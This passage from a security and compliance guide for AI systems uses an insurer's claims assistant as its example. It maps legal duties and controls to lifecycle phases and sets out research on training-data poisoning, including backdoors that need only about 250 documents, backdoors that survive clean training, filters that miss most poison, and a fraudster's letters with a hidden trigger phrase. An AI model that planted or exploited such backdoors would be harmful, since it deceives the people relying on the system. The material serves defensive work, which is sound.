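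Not every security patch requires a new assessment. For each update, the provider should record whether it affects the system's compliance or purpose, who decided this and which tests they used. This record also helps with systems that were in use before the high-risk rules started, because the Act's recitals treat a "significant change" in design as equivalent to a substantial modification.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

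General-purpose models, such as large language models, can perform many different tasks. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties apply now, but providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

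The law doesn't define "adequate", but the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025 is more detailed. Firms that sign its safety and security chapter commit to a written security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outside groups. They then choose measures to meet that goal. For unreleased weights, the code suggests a register of every device and location that holds them, strict access control, and encryption in storage and in transit. Firms may use other measures if they protect the model equally well.

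The security commitment starts during development and lasts until the firm publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so it is one of the few rules that still apply when a model is retired. It does not cover a model less capable than one anyone can already download. Signatories also agree to report a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days.

Article 55 binds every provider of such a model, whether or not it signs the voluntary code. The European Parliament notes that only harmonised standards bring a presumption of conformity, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models. The code still gives a provider a recognised way to demonstrate compliance, but a signature proves little without access logs, test reports and records of fixes.

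### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that firms supply on the EU market and that connects to a device or network. It covers AI applications that customers install and the manufacturer's remote services that those applications need to work. It generally doesn't cover online services offered without such a product, or software that a firm builds only for itself.

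Manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people will use the product for less time. They must list the product's main software components, test it regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay, provide free security updates and give outsiders a way to report flaws. Each security update must remain available for at least ten years or until the support period ends, whichever is later. These duties begin on 11 December 2027.

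Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The first two deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification.

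The Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act can apply to the same product. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council added a cross-reference to the AI Act, under which a high-risk system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. This avoids a second cybersecurity assessment but doesn't cover accuracy or robustness.

### State laws in the United States

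California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must explain, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

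The law lets developers choose their security controls. Its advantage is that large developers must keep the commitments they publish, so outsiders can check whether they do. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, a much narrower rule than the EU code's.

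New York's RAISE Act, a similar law for large frontier developers, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

### The duties in one table

The table maps the main legal duties to the six phases. Articles cited without the name of a law are from the AI Act. Articles 9 to 43, 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems. Some of the records, such as the technical documentation, logs and declaration of conformity, are named in the law. The rest are suggestions based on what each duty requires.

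| Phase | Duty | Who bears it | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Govern the data (Art. 10) | Provider | Data origins, cleaning steps, bias checks | For each data set |
| All phases | Manage risks (Art. 9) | Provider | Dated risk register and decisions | Continuing |
| Development | Write technical documentation (Art. 11) | Provider | Annex IV file with version history | Before release, then after changes |
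| Development to retirement | Protect the model and its infrastructure (Art. 55) | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Security goal, access logs, test reports | Continuing |
| Evaluation | Test performance and security (Art. 9 and 15) | Provider | Thresholds set in advance, signed test reports | Before release, then as risks change |
| Evaluation | Assess conformity (Art. 43) | Provider, sometimes with an outside body | Assessment file, declaration of conformity | Before release and after a substantial modification |
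| Deployment | Assign oversight and inform workers (Art. 26) | Operator | Names, training records, notices | Before use; oversight continues |
| Deployment | Publish a transparency report (SB 53) | Frontier developer | Dated public report | For each new or substantially modified model |
| Delivery | Record and keep logs (Art. 12 and 26) | Provider and operator | Logs, proof that staff can retrieve them | Continuing |
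| Delivery | Monitor the system (Art. 26 and 72) | Provider and operator | Monitoring plan, results, follow-up | Continuing |
| Delivery | Report serious incidents (Art. 73) | Provider, with information from the operator | Timeline, report, investigation file | After each incident |
| Delivery | Fix vulnerabilities (Cyber Resilience Act) | Manufacturer | Component list, repair records, update notices | Throughout the support period |
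| Retirement | Keep technical documentation (Art. 18) | Provider | Archive index | Ten years from entry into service |

Of these duties, only conformity assessment resembles a one-time approval, and even then a substantial modification can require a new assessment. A declaration of conformity made at launch is therefore poor evidence that the system still complies two years later.

### What the insurer would have to do

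Annex III includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims handling. Assuming the insurer operates in the EU and uses the assistant only to process claims, the system is probably not high-risk. That would change if the insurer adapted it to help underwriters price health policies.

If the assistant is not high-risk, the AI Act requires fairly little, and Articles 9 to 15, 26, 72 and 73 don't apply. The insurer must still support its staff's understanding of AI. If the assistant also drafts letters, the insurer may have to mark the text as AI-generated in a machine-detectable form, though there is an exception for help with standard editing.

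Other laws apply whatever the assistant's class under the AI Act. EU data protection law requires security appropriate to the risk and, in most cases, a report to the authority within 72 hours of discovering a breach of personal data. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, requires them to manage technology risks, test their systems, report major incidents and keep a register of contracts with technology suppliers. If a prompt injection exposed claimants' medical details, the insurer would have to deal with both laws.

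The insurer is also unlikely to become the provider of a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally takes on that role only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the 200,000 letters average 500 tokens (words or parts of words), one pass through them is 100 million tokens, while a base model might be trained on 10 trillion, or 100,000 times as many.

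If the assistant were high-risk and entered service after 2 December 2027, the insurer would have the duties of both provider and operator. It would have to document the letters, manage risks, set test thresholds, carry out its own conformity assessment, register the system, keep logs, monitor performance and report serious incidents. It would also have to tell people when the system helps make decisions about them and, if it were used to price life or health insurance, assess the effects on their fundamental rights before first use.

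Some duties are lighter for financial firms. The insurer could meet the operator's monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, keep its logs with the records that law requires, and build post-market monitoring into its existing systems. If it already has equivalent reporting duties, Article 73 would require it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights law. It would still need testing and the security that Article 15 requires.

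The open-weight model could cause the most difficulty. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose models. The insurer would therefore seem to need an agreement with the model's publisher. Before choosing the model, it should find out whether the publisher will sign one.

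## Building the matrix of controls and phases

A control-phase matrix is a table that lists, for each control, the phases it applies to, its owner, its evidence and when somebody has to repeat it. It turns catalogues and legal duties into tasks for particular people. An organisation can build one in six steps:

1. List the assets and the organisation's role for each.
2. List the threats, and note where each one enters, where someone could detect it and where it does harm.
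3. Select controls from a catalogue and set aside those the organisation already runs.
4. Give each control its phases, one accountable owner, its evidence, an interval and triggers.
5. Set the conditions for each gate.
6. Look for empty cells and for controls without an owner.

The insurer can again serve as an example. Its owners, intervals and thresholds are invented and don't come from any catalogue.

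### Assets and roles

The insurer's main assets are the claim letters, the downloaded model, the fine-tuned weights, the application with its system prompt, the test set, the logs and the rented machines. The asset list should also include copies. Suppose the letters are in the claims archive, the training folder and a nightly backup, and a data scientist has 2,000 of them on a laptop. If the list includes only the training folder, nobody will protect the laptop copy now or delete it when the insurer retires the model.

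The insurer's role differs by asset. It is the data custodian for the letters, a customer for the rented machines and a model provider for the new weights. It can check the downloaded model's file and test the model, but it cannot control how the publisher trained it.

The US Department of Defense's guide to choosing controls for its own AI systems (DoD, 2025) separates the AI model from the infrastructure layer that hosts it, and marks which of the two each control applies to. The insurer could do the same, since disk encryption protects the weights from someone who steals the disk but doesn't protect the model from learning from poisoned letters.

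### Where threats enter and where they do harm

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* is a good starting point for the list of threats. For each of 15 risks, it gives the parts of a system where the risk is introduced, exposed and mitigated. "Exposed" covers both where someone can recognise a risk and where someone runs into it. These are better kept separate because they can fall in different phases, as with the poisoned letters.

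The table does this for five of the insurer's threats.

| Threat | Enters | Someone could detect it | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned letters | Preparation | Preparation, evaluation, delivery | Delivery |
| Tampered base model | Development | Development, evaluation | Delivery |
| Theft of letters or weights | Any phase | The same phase, from access and network logs | From the theft onwards |
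| Prompt injection | Delivery | Evaluation (the weakness), delivery (the attempts) | Delivery |
| Forgotten copies of letters | Whenever someone makes a copy | Any phase, by searching for copies | Mostly after retirement |

Prompt injection needs two entries for detection because malicious inputs arrive when the model is in use, but the weakness they exploit is already in the model. Google calls this weakness inherent because a model can confuse instructions with the data it is reading. Testers can therefore measure it before any real attacks occur.

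The list should also include risks that don't involve an attack. CoSAI (2025) found no direct match for some of Google's 15 risks in ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The unmatched risks include training on data without permission and keeping data for too long, because these are mainly questions of policy and compliance. They are serious risks for the insurer. If the insurer listed only attacks, it would have little reason to include a control for deleting the letters.

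### Selecting controls and setting aside existing ones

Suppose the insurer selects 60 controls from the ETSI and CSA documents. Its IT department already runs 35 of them for the whole company, but six of those don't cover the rented machines. That leaves 29 controls in place and 31 to build or extend.

The 29 existing controls should stay in the matrix, each with an owner and evidence. DoD uses the term "inheritance" when a model benefits from a control that the infrastructure layer already has. It wants the model's developers to see the weaknesses found in the infrastructure so that they know how much protection the model inherits. For example, a company-wide log-in system may cover the claims staff but not the program that trains the model.

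### How NIST derives its controls

NIST's draft overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026) uses its own version of steps 2 to 4. It starts from a taxonomy (NIST, 2025) that sorts attacks by criteria including lifecycle stage and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST maps these attacks to controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls that belong to the moderate baseline, the standard set for systems where a security failure would have serious but not severe effects, and assumes that the organisation has them. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to AI.

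NIST links least privilege, for example, to two kinds of attack in the taxonomy and notes that the control is in the moderate baseline. The organisation should therefore already limit what its staff and programs can access. The tailoring adds AI-specific measures, such as separate accounts for the training pipeline, the live model and the monitoring software, each limited to the data and computers it needs.

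An advantage of the method is that every control comes with a reason. DoD also goes from threats to phases to controls, but less precisely. It lists 23 threats for deployment and use next to one paragraph of mitigations, followed by a long table of controls that aren't linked to individual threats. A firm that decides one of the 23 threats doesn't apply can't tell which controls it can drop.

NIST's links between controls and attack codes still need checking. The draft ties its control for detecting denial of service to just one attack code, which it also uses for the theft of information from a model. This is probably a mistake. In November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition of the taxonomy, which focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December. A firm that records attack codes in its matrix should note which edition they come from.

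A method that starts from attacks will also miss any phase for which the taxonomy lists no attacks. In a presentation, Vassilev, one of the taxonomy's authors, lists only two learning stages, training and deployment. This may partly explain why the overlay has no tag for retirement. DoD's guide has a short section on decommissioning but no table of controls for it.

NIST's template for each control has fields for the baseline, the phases, assumptions, tailoring and attack codes. It has no fields for an owner or evidence, so the insurer would have to add both.

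### Three phase tags, one of them doubtful

The phases NIST assigns vary by control, as three of its examples show. NIST tags least privilege as "continuous", since people and programs need access limits at all times. It tags baseline configuration, an approved record of how a system is set up, for training and maintenance. It tags prevention of exfiltration, which means stopping data from leaving without permission, for deployment and maintenance.

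NIST leaves training out of the exfiltration control because theft may do less damage at that stage and ordinary IT measures may prevent it. That reasoning is doubtful for the insurer. During preparation and training, 200,000 letters are in one folder, and a thief who gets in can copy them all at once. After launch, an attacker who can only query the model would have to extract them piece by piece. Google warns that insiders, and outsiders using hijacked insider accounts, can also steal weights from development and build environments.

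The assumption about ordinary IT measures also has a weakness, because NIST's moderate baseline doesn't include the exfiltration control. A firm with only the baseline would have general protection at the edge of its network during training, but perhaps nothing designed to stop large numbers of the letters from being copied out.

NIST's choice is easier to defend for the part of the control that is new with AI, stopping people from extracting training data by using the model, because nobody can do that before the model exists. CoSAI also assigns model theft to deployment and live operation. Even so, the insurer should mark this control for every phase and list a different task for each. Before launch, the security team blocks bulk copying from the letters folder. After launch, it also looks for long series of queries that seem designed to extract letters.

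### Owners, evidence and repetition

CoSAI's rule of one accountable party should apply to each entry in the matrix. Under DoD's division of responsibilities, project, data and system owners define access policies and grant permissions, cybersecurity teams help implement access controls, and data scientists make sure confidential information is handled properly. Without a single accountable party, each group could reasonably assume that another removes the account of someone who has left. The accountable party should be a person or a post, such as the head of claims data, because "IT" is too vague.

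For each control in its framework, Google lists who can implement it: the model's creators, the organisations that use the model, or both. Because some controls list both, a firm can use the list to find candidates but not to settle who is accountable.

The Cloud Security Alliance suggests using model documentation, training data sets, usage logs, security configurations and output tests as evidence. It also recommends that each live system be traceable to its model version and training data. Once the insurer has retrained the model, a test report that doesn't identify the version is nearly useless, because readers can't tell which version was tested.

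Besides its annual audit, the Cloud Security Alliance calls for assessments after significant changes, such as new models, new regulations and security incidents. "Significant" is a poor trigger by itself, because NIST warns that even minor configuration changes can greatly alter how a model behaves. The insurer could instead list the changes that count, such as any change to the weights, the system prompt, the filter or the serving software. It would then need only a change log to tell when an assessment is due. The right interval between assessments depends mainly on how fast the threat changes and how much harm could build up in the meantime.

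The table shows ten of the insurer's 60 controls.

| Control | Phases | Owner | Evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record and check the source of letters | Preparation | Head of claims data | Source, date and checker for each batch | Every new batch |
| Remove personal details from letters | Preparation | Head of claims data | Results of a random sample | Every new batch |
| Verify the downloaded model and software | Development | Lead machine-learning engineer | Fingerprint comparison, component list | Every download |
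| Limit access | All six | One for each phase | Access lists and logs | Every quarter; when staff change jobs; at each change of phase |
| Prevent bulk copying and extraction | All six | Head of security operations | Alerts and what staff did about them | All the time |
| Test for injection and hidden triggers | Evaluation | Head of security testing | Signed report naming the model version | Before each release; when a new kind of attack appears |
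| Compare weights and settings with the approved versions | Deployment, delivery | Platform manager | Start-up log, list of differences | Every start-up; weekly |
| Install and tune the input filter | Deployment | Application manager | Test results at the chosen threshold | Every release |
| Review filter alerts | Delivery | Service manager | Alert log with decisions | Every working day |
| Archive or delete letters, weights and logs | Retirement | Records manager | Deletion record matched to the asset list | At shutdown; when a retention period ends |

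The filter has two rows because the task, the owner and the evidence all change after launch, which is a good general reason to split a row. An engineer at the insurer is responsible for verifying the downloaded model because the insurer has no contract with the publisher and can't hold it to anything in the matrix.

### One control through all six phases

Access control has a single row in the table, but it is really six entries.

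| Phase | What the control means at the insurer | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Four claims staff and two data scientists may open the letters | Head of claims data |
| Development | Two engineers may overwrite the weights; the training program may read only cleaned letters | Lead machine-learning engineer |
| Evaluation | Testers may use the model and the test set; the engineers who train the model may not see the test set | Head of security testing |
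| Deployment | Only the release program may copy approved weights to the live server | Platform manager |
| Delivery | 3,000 staff may send requests, but each can see only their own | Service manager |
| Retirement | Nobody may run the model; two records staff may open the archive | Records manager |

RAND's detailed guidance follows a similar progression. In the design stage, RAND focuses on access to sensitive data and training systems. At deployment, it focuses on the weights, which it wants firms to encrypt, restrict by role and keep on secure servers rather than local devices. For the live service, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* also covers user interfaces and operator tools.

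Changes of phase are risky because access doesn't end unless somebody removes it. The two data scientists, for example, need the letters during preparation but not after launch. NIST expects permissions to change over the lifecycle, but its single "continuous" tag doesn't indicate when. The insurer therefore updates permissions at each change of phase. The outgoing owner removes the old ones, the new owner grants new ones, and both sign the list.

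The evidence also changes between phases. During preparation, one person can read the whole log of who opened the folder. During delivery, the service receives 30,000 requests a day, so the service manager needs software that flags unusual activity, such as a clerk suddenly sending 900 requests in a night.

### Setting the gate conditions

A gate condition should use evidence that the matrix already requires. Otherwise the gate turns into a meeting where people say they feel confident. DoD advises teams to work out with the official who authorises the system precisely what each gate must check, and admits that no single set of criteria suits every system. The insurer could use these conditions:

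- Preparation to development: every batch has a source record, and a random sample of 500 letters contains no personal details.
- Development to evaluation: the fingerprints of the downloaded files match the publisher's, and the component list is complete.
- Evaluation to deployment: accuracy is at least 94%, and fewer than 1% of test injections succeed.
- Deployment to delivery: the weights on the server are the ones the testers approved, a named person will read the alerts, and the team has practised restoring the previous version.
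- Delivery to retirement: the asset list includes every copy, and each item is marked for archiving or deletion.

Whoever approves a gate should know how many letters could still contain personal details after a sample check finds none. If a share p of the letters still contains them, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 500 is (1 − p)^500, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.6%. A clean sample is therefore good evidence that the share is below about 0.6%, but 0.6% of 200,000 is still 1,200 letters, so the insurer may want a larger sample.

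The injection threshold also looks stricter than it is. The insurer receives 30 hostile requests a day, or about 11,000 a year. If just under 1% succeeded, which the gate would allow, there would be about 110 successful attacks a year before counting any the filter stopped. Real attacks may also be more or less effective than those in the test. The 1% threshold may still be right, but the person who signs off on it should also see the yearly estimate.

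The insurer also needs a rule for when a system fails a condition. Under DoD's guide, if a team can't fix a high or critical finding before deployment, the authorising official must either refuse the system or justify the decision in a plan that tracks the remaining work. The insurer could also make exceptions expire on a set date unless someone renews them. DoD also wants teams to retest the model after fixing the infrastructure, since the fix may have changed how the model works.

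### Looking for gaps

The insurer's matrix has ten rows and six phases, which make 60 cells, and 21 of them are filled. Most of the other 39 are empty for good reason. For example, there are no filter alerts to read during data preparation. But a cell can also be empty because nobody thought about it. The insurer should write "not needed" and a short reason in each cell that doesn't need a control, so that the cells left blank are the ones someone still has to review.

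Tracing each threat through the matrix is also useful, because a phase can have many controls and still miss a threat. For poisoned letters, the source check covers preparation and the test for hidden triggers covers evaluation. In delivery, the insurer compares the weights with the approved version, but they would match because the approved version is itself poisoned. The insurer also reviews filter alerts, but a fraudster's letter that uses an odd phrase as the trigger contains no instructions for the filter to catch. None of the ten controls would detect the false payments. The insurer needs another row, perhaps for a monthly review in which the fraud team checks claims that the assistant advised paying when similar past claims were refused.

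To find controls without an owner, the insurer can ask each named person to confirm in writing that they are responsible for the control and have the time and authority to carry it out. Some will probably reply that they thought someone else was responsible.

### Common faults

The easiest way to fill in a matrix is to mark every control for every phase. RAND's overview table comes close, with ticks in 54 of its 60 cells. RAND says the repetition is intentional, because the same kind of control may need different tools and decisions at each stage. That is reasonable for an overview backed by detailed tables, but in a firm's own matrix, so many ticks would hide any real gap. A firm can check for this by asking what each control's owner does differently in each phase. The ticks mean little if the answer is the same for every phase or if there isn't one.

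The opposite fault is to place all the controls against a threat in the phase where the harm appears. In its method note, CoSAI assigns phases according to where a risk enters, where it shows and where measures against it work best, and it admits that this involves judgement. One of its examples assigns prompt injection only to live operation, but its general rules also assign it to evaluation, so that firms test for the weakness before launch. A firm that copied the example would leave out those tests.

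Another common fault is that nobody owns the hand-over between developer and operator. At the insurer, the data science team might assume that IT operations will set the filter's threshold, while operations assumes that the threshold came with the model. Or the publisher of the base model might announce a serious flaw, and nobody at the insurer reads the announcement. The problem is not limited to the insurer. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the matters that still need clarifying. A firm can find such gaps by separately asking both teams who does each task on the first day after launch, then looking for tasks that each team assigns to the other.

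Finally, firms often accept a policy document as evidence that a control ran. This mistake is easy to spot because such documents contain no results and cover no particular period. A quick test is to pick an ordinary date, such as 14 May, and ask for the record of that day's review of filter alerts. Within a few minutes, the service manager should be able to produce the alerts, the decisions and the name of the person who made them.

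## Preparation: securing the training data

Most of the preparation work in the insurer's matrix protects the 200,000 claim letters, and the order of that work matters. The insurer has to decide what belongs in the data set before signing it. Screening for planted letters should come before masking, because masking removes the names and account numbers that could link many letters to one sender.

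### Permission and source checks

The Cloud Security Alliance requires a firm to get data owners' authorisation before using production data, meaning data from its live business, in any other environment (control DSP-15). At the insurer, the head of claims data could approve each batch of letters in writing, state its purpose and leave out any that are part of a lawsuit. ETSI also requires data custodians to check that the system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. A tool for claims staff, who already read such letters, would pass that check more easily than a public chatbot.

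The source check verifies whether each letter comes from the claims archive. It mainly takes staff time, and it catches files that somebody slipped into the folder. It misses the fraudster's letters because they are genuine entries in the archive. Anyone with a policy can write to the claims department, so the archive, like a public website, can contain text written by an attacker.

The risk from public websites has been well known since 2023, when Carlini and colleagues described two cheap ways to poison data sets collected from the web. Some data sets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy an expired domain on the list and change what later downloaders receive. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) puts the price of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, at roughly $60. The other method is to edit Wikipedia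 just before a scheduled snapshot, which preserves the edit even if volunteers soon reverse it. According to the NSA guidance, attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The insurer doesn't collect web data itself, but the publisher of its base model probably did.

### Provenance records

ETSI expects poisoned public data to be discovered only after training, if at all. Developers therefore need to record when they collected the data as well as its source address, because the content at an address can change. Suppose a website reports that attackers controlled it from 3 to 9 May. A developer who copied the site on 12 April can keep the data, but one who copied it on 5 May has to remove it. Without the collection dates, both would have to treat the data as suspect.

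For each letter, the insurer could record the claim number, arrival date, sender, bank account for payment, and every later change to the text. The Cloud Security Alliance's provenance control (DSP-20) requires firms to document and trace their data sources. Its auditors look for a record of every transformation and for version control that links data sets to the models trained on them. The NSA guidance recommends a signed, append-only ledger, which lets people add entries but not secretly alter old ones.

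For example, if the fraud team identifies a suspicious bank account 14 months after launch, an engineer can use these records to find the 63 letters that named the account and the two model versions trained on those letters. Without the records, the insurer may have to discard the whole training set.

The ledger takes little work to create during collection because the archive already holds most of the fields. But if a fraudster uses many stolen identities, nothing in it connects the entries. The ledger also contains personal data, and the insurer should store it apart from the masked letters because anyone with both could undo the masking.

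### Hashes and signatures

The file fingerprints used for the model weights, known as cryptographic hashes, can protect the letters too. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The insurer can combine them in four steps:

1. Compute a hash for each letter and put all the hashes in one list.
2. Have the head of claims data sign the list.
3. Save every correction or masked copy as a new version, signed by whoever made it.
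4. Check the signature and the hashes before each training run.

If the database fails this kind of check, the NSA guidance says to abort the training and audit the whole database. The individual hashes help by showing which letters changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's data integrity control (DSP-23) similarly requires regular validation, versioning and restrictions on unauthorised changes.

At about two kilobytes a letter, the full set is 400 megabytes, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds. Protecting the signing keys and getting staff to sign every revision take more effort. The main limitation is that a hash only proves that a letter hasn't changed since somebody signed the list, so the signature will still be valid if the letter was poisoned before then.

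### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and generally gave larger models more text. To create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger phrase, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens.

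With 250 poisoned documents in their training data, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, but the attack worked about as well on that model as on models trained on far less clean text.

In these runs the trigger only made the models produce gibberish. It didn't extract data or bypass safety rules, and Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team's fine-tuning experiments are closer to the insurer's situation. In those, the researchers trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to comply with dangerous requests when the trigger appeared. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to switch from English to German. The switch worked more than 80% of the time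 after 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour and the training settings. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo et al., 2026) reports 161 fine-tuning experiments in which a model learned to add a hidden command to its normal work. Attacks with fewer than 750 poisoned examples failed, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. Linking an odd phrase to payment is a simpler behaviour, so the insurer should probably plan for the lower figures.

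These results undercut the NSA guidance's suggestion to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples. That advice works better against errors that lower a model's general quality. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measured how much worse models predicted clean text as the poisoned share ε of their training data grew. The decline roughly followed C·ε^a, where C and a are constants fitted to the results. Adding clean data lowers ε, which limits this damage, but it does little against a hidden trigger.

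### Whether later training removes the poison

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened their backdoors. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 corrective examples cut the trigger's success rate to below 30%. But a firm that has been attacked usually won't know which behaviour to correct, as the researchers did.

Newer results are less reassuring. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained them on only clean data to act as computer-operating agents. The backdoor survived this training and was stronger in the larger models. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts. Ordinary capability tests did not reveal the backdoor.

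That was around 100 million poisoned tokens, compared with about 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. However, Hu and colleagues still saw some attacks succeed on the largest model at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens.

Other kinds of poisoning fade with later training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports experiments that used planted discussions to make models favour one name over another. After instruction training, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. General preferences like this probably fade more than triggered behaviour because ordinary training data often bears on them but almost never contains a secret trigger. The insurer can't rely on later training to remove either kind of poison, because fine-tuning on the letters is its last training step.

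### Screening for poison

The Cloud Security Alliance's control DSP-21 requires measures to prevent data poisoning and to detect it continuously. The usual method is anomaly detection, in which software flags examples that differ statistically from the rest. It works best on crude attacks, such as random characters or hundreds of near-identical letters.

Well-written poisoned examples are much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several filters, including a language model as judge, on 100 poisoned examples mixed with 5,040 clean ones. Most set-ups found no poisoned examples. The best still missed most of them and had an F1 score of 0.378, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missed examples and false alarms both lower the score. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary, relevant training data.

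More elaborate filters may do better. *GradSentry* (2026) describes a filter that calculates how each example would change the model's weights and removes examples with an unusual pattern. In the paper's tests, it reliably removed poisoned examples across several types of attack. Running a separate calculation for every example can take a lot of memory, and the tests covered only supervised fine-tuning. The insurer uses supervised fine-tuning, so the filter would be worth trying.

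Staff also have to review the letters that a filter flags. If it flags 2% of them, that is 4,000 letters, or about 133 hours of work at two minutes each. The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps include checking that a firm has monitoring tools, but a tool can run every day and find nothing. The insurer could measure its filter by adding 50 harmless test letters with a made-up trigger to a copy of the data. If the filter finds only 12, the insurer has little reason to trust a clean result.

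### What reading 1,000 letters can find

The insurer could also have claims staff read a random sample of the letters. If 250 of the 200,000 letters are poisoned and staff read 1,000, each poisoned letter has a 0.5% chance of being in the sample. The chance of missing all 250 is about 0.995^250, or 29%, so staff have a 71% chance of seeing at least one. If only 50 letters are poisoned, that chance falls to 22%.

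| Poisoned letters | Chance that 1,000 readings include at least one | Readings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 71% | about 2,400 |
| 100 | 39% | about 5,900 |
| 50 | 22% | about 11,600 |

At two minutes a letter, reading 1,000 takes 33 hours. Reading 11,600 takes nearly ten working weeks.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that a reader recognises a poisoned letter on sight. The only clue in the fraudster's letters is an odd phrase that means nothing when seen in only one letter. If readers notice one poisoned letter in ten, the 71% chance drops to 12%.

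A clean sample doesn't prove much either. If 1,000 random letters contain no poison, the insurer can be 95% confident that the poisoned share is below about 0.3%. But 0.3% of 200,000 is 600 letters, more than enough for the attacks that Souly and colleagues tested. And if the readers find a planted letter, nearly all the others are still in the folder. The discovery is useful mainly because it alerts staff, who can then use the provenance records to look for letters with the same sender, account or phrase.

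Spot checks are good at finding common faults. If 5% of the letters are badly scanned, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including at least one bad scan. But spot checks can't rule out a rare, deliberate attack.

For that threat, the insurer would do better to limit how many letters any one source can contribute. If it accepts at most five letters per bank account, a fraudster who needs 250 must control 50 accounts. The NSA guidance similarly suggests trusting a captioned image from the web only if it appears on many different sites. The limit would exclude some legitimate letters, especially from repair firms that are paid directly, but with 200,000 letters the insurer can probably spare them.

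### Removing or masking personal details

A language model can memorise parts of its training text and repeat them to users, so the insurer should remove personal details before training. It can delete these details or mask them by substituting realistic false ones. Masking usually suits training better, because live letters contain names and would look quite different from training letters full of blanks.

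The NSA guidance recommends masking but gives no error rate for it, so the insurer has to measure its own. Suppose each letter has five identifying details, a million in all, and the software masks 99.5% of them, leaving 5,000 exposed. If each is in a different letter, 2.5% of the letters are affected, and checking 500 letters at the gate would almost certainly reveal some. To have an even chance of passing, the insurer would have to reduce the number of affected letters to about 280.

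Masking also misses indirect clues. A letter about a rare operation on the only vet in a small village identifies the claimant even if the name is masked. Removing the operation and the occupation would help, but a claims model may need both.

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. During training, the software limits how much each letter can change the weights and adds random noise. In its basic form, the guarantee compares two data sets D and D′ that differ by one letter. For any set S of possible trained models:

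P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

Here ε is the privacy budget, unrelated to the poisoned share above. If ε is 1, including a letter can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. If ε is 8, the factor is almost 3,000, which is a very weak guarantee. A smaller ε requires more noise and usually makes the model less accurate. The guarantee is also weaker for a claimant with several letters, because ten letters multiply ε by ten. For the same reason, it offers little protection against 250 planted letters.

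The Cloud Security Alliance wants firms to choose such techniques based on a risk and privacy analysis (DSP-22). The insurer should start with masking, which is simpler and keeps many details out of the model. Differential privacy is worth the loss of accuracy if tests show that the model still repeats passages from letters.

### Restricted storage

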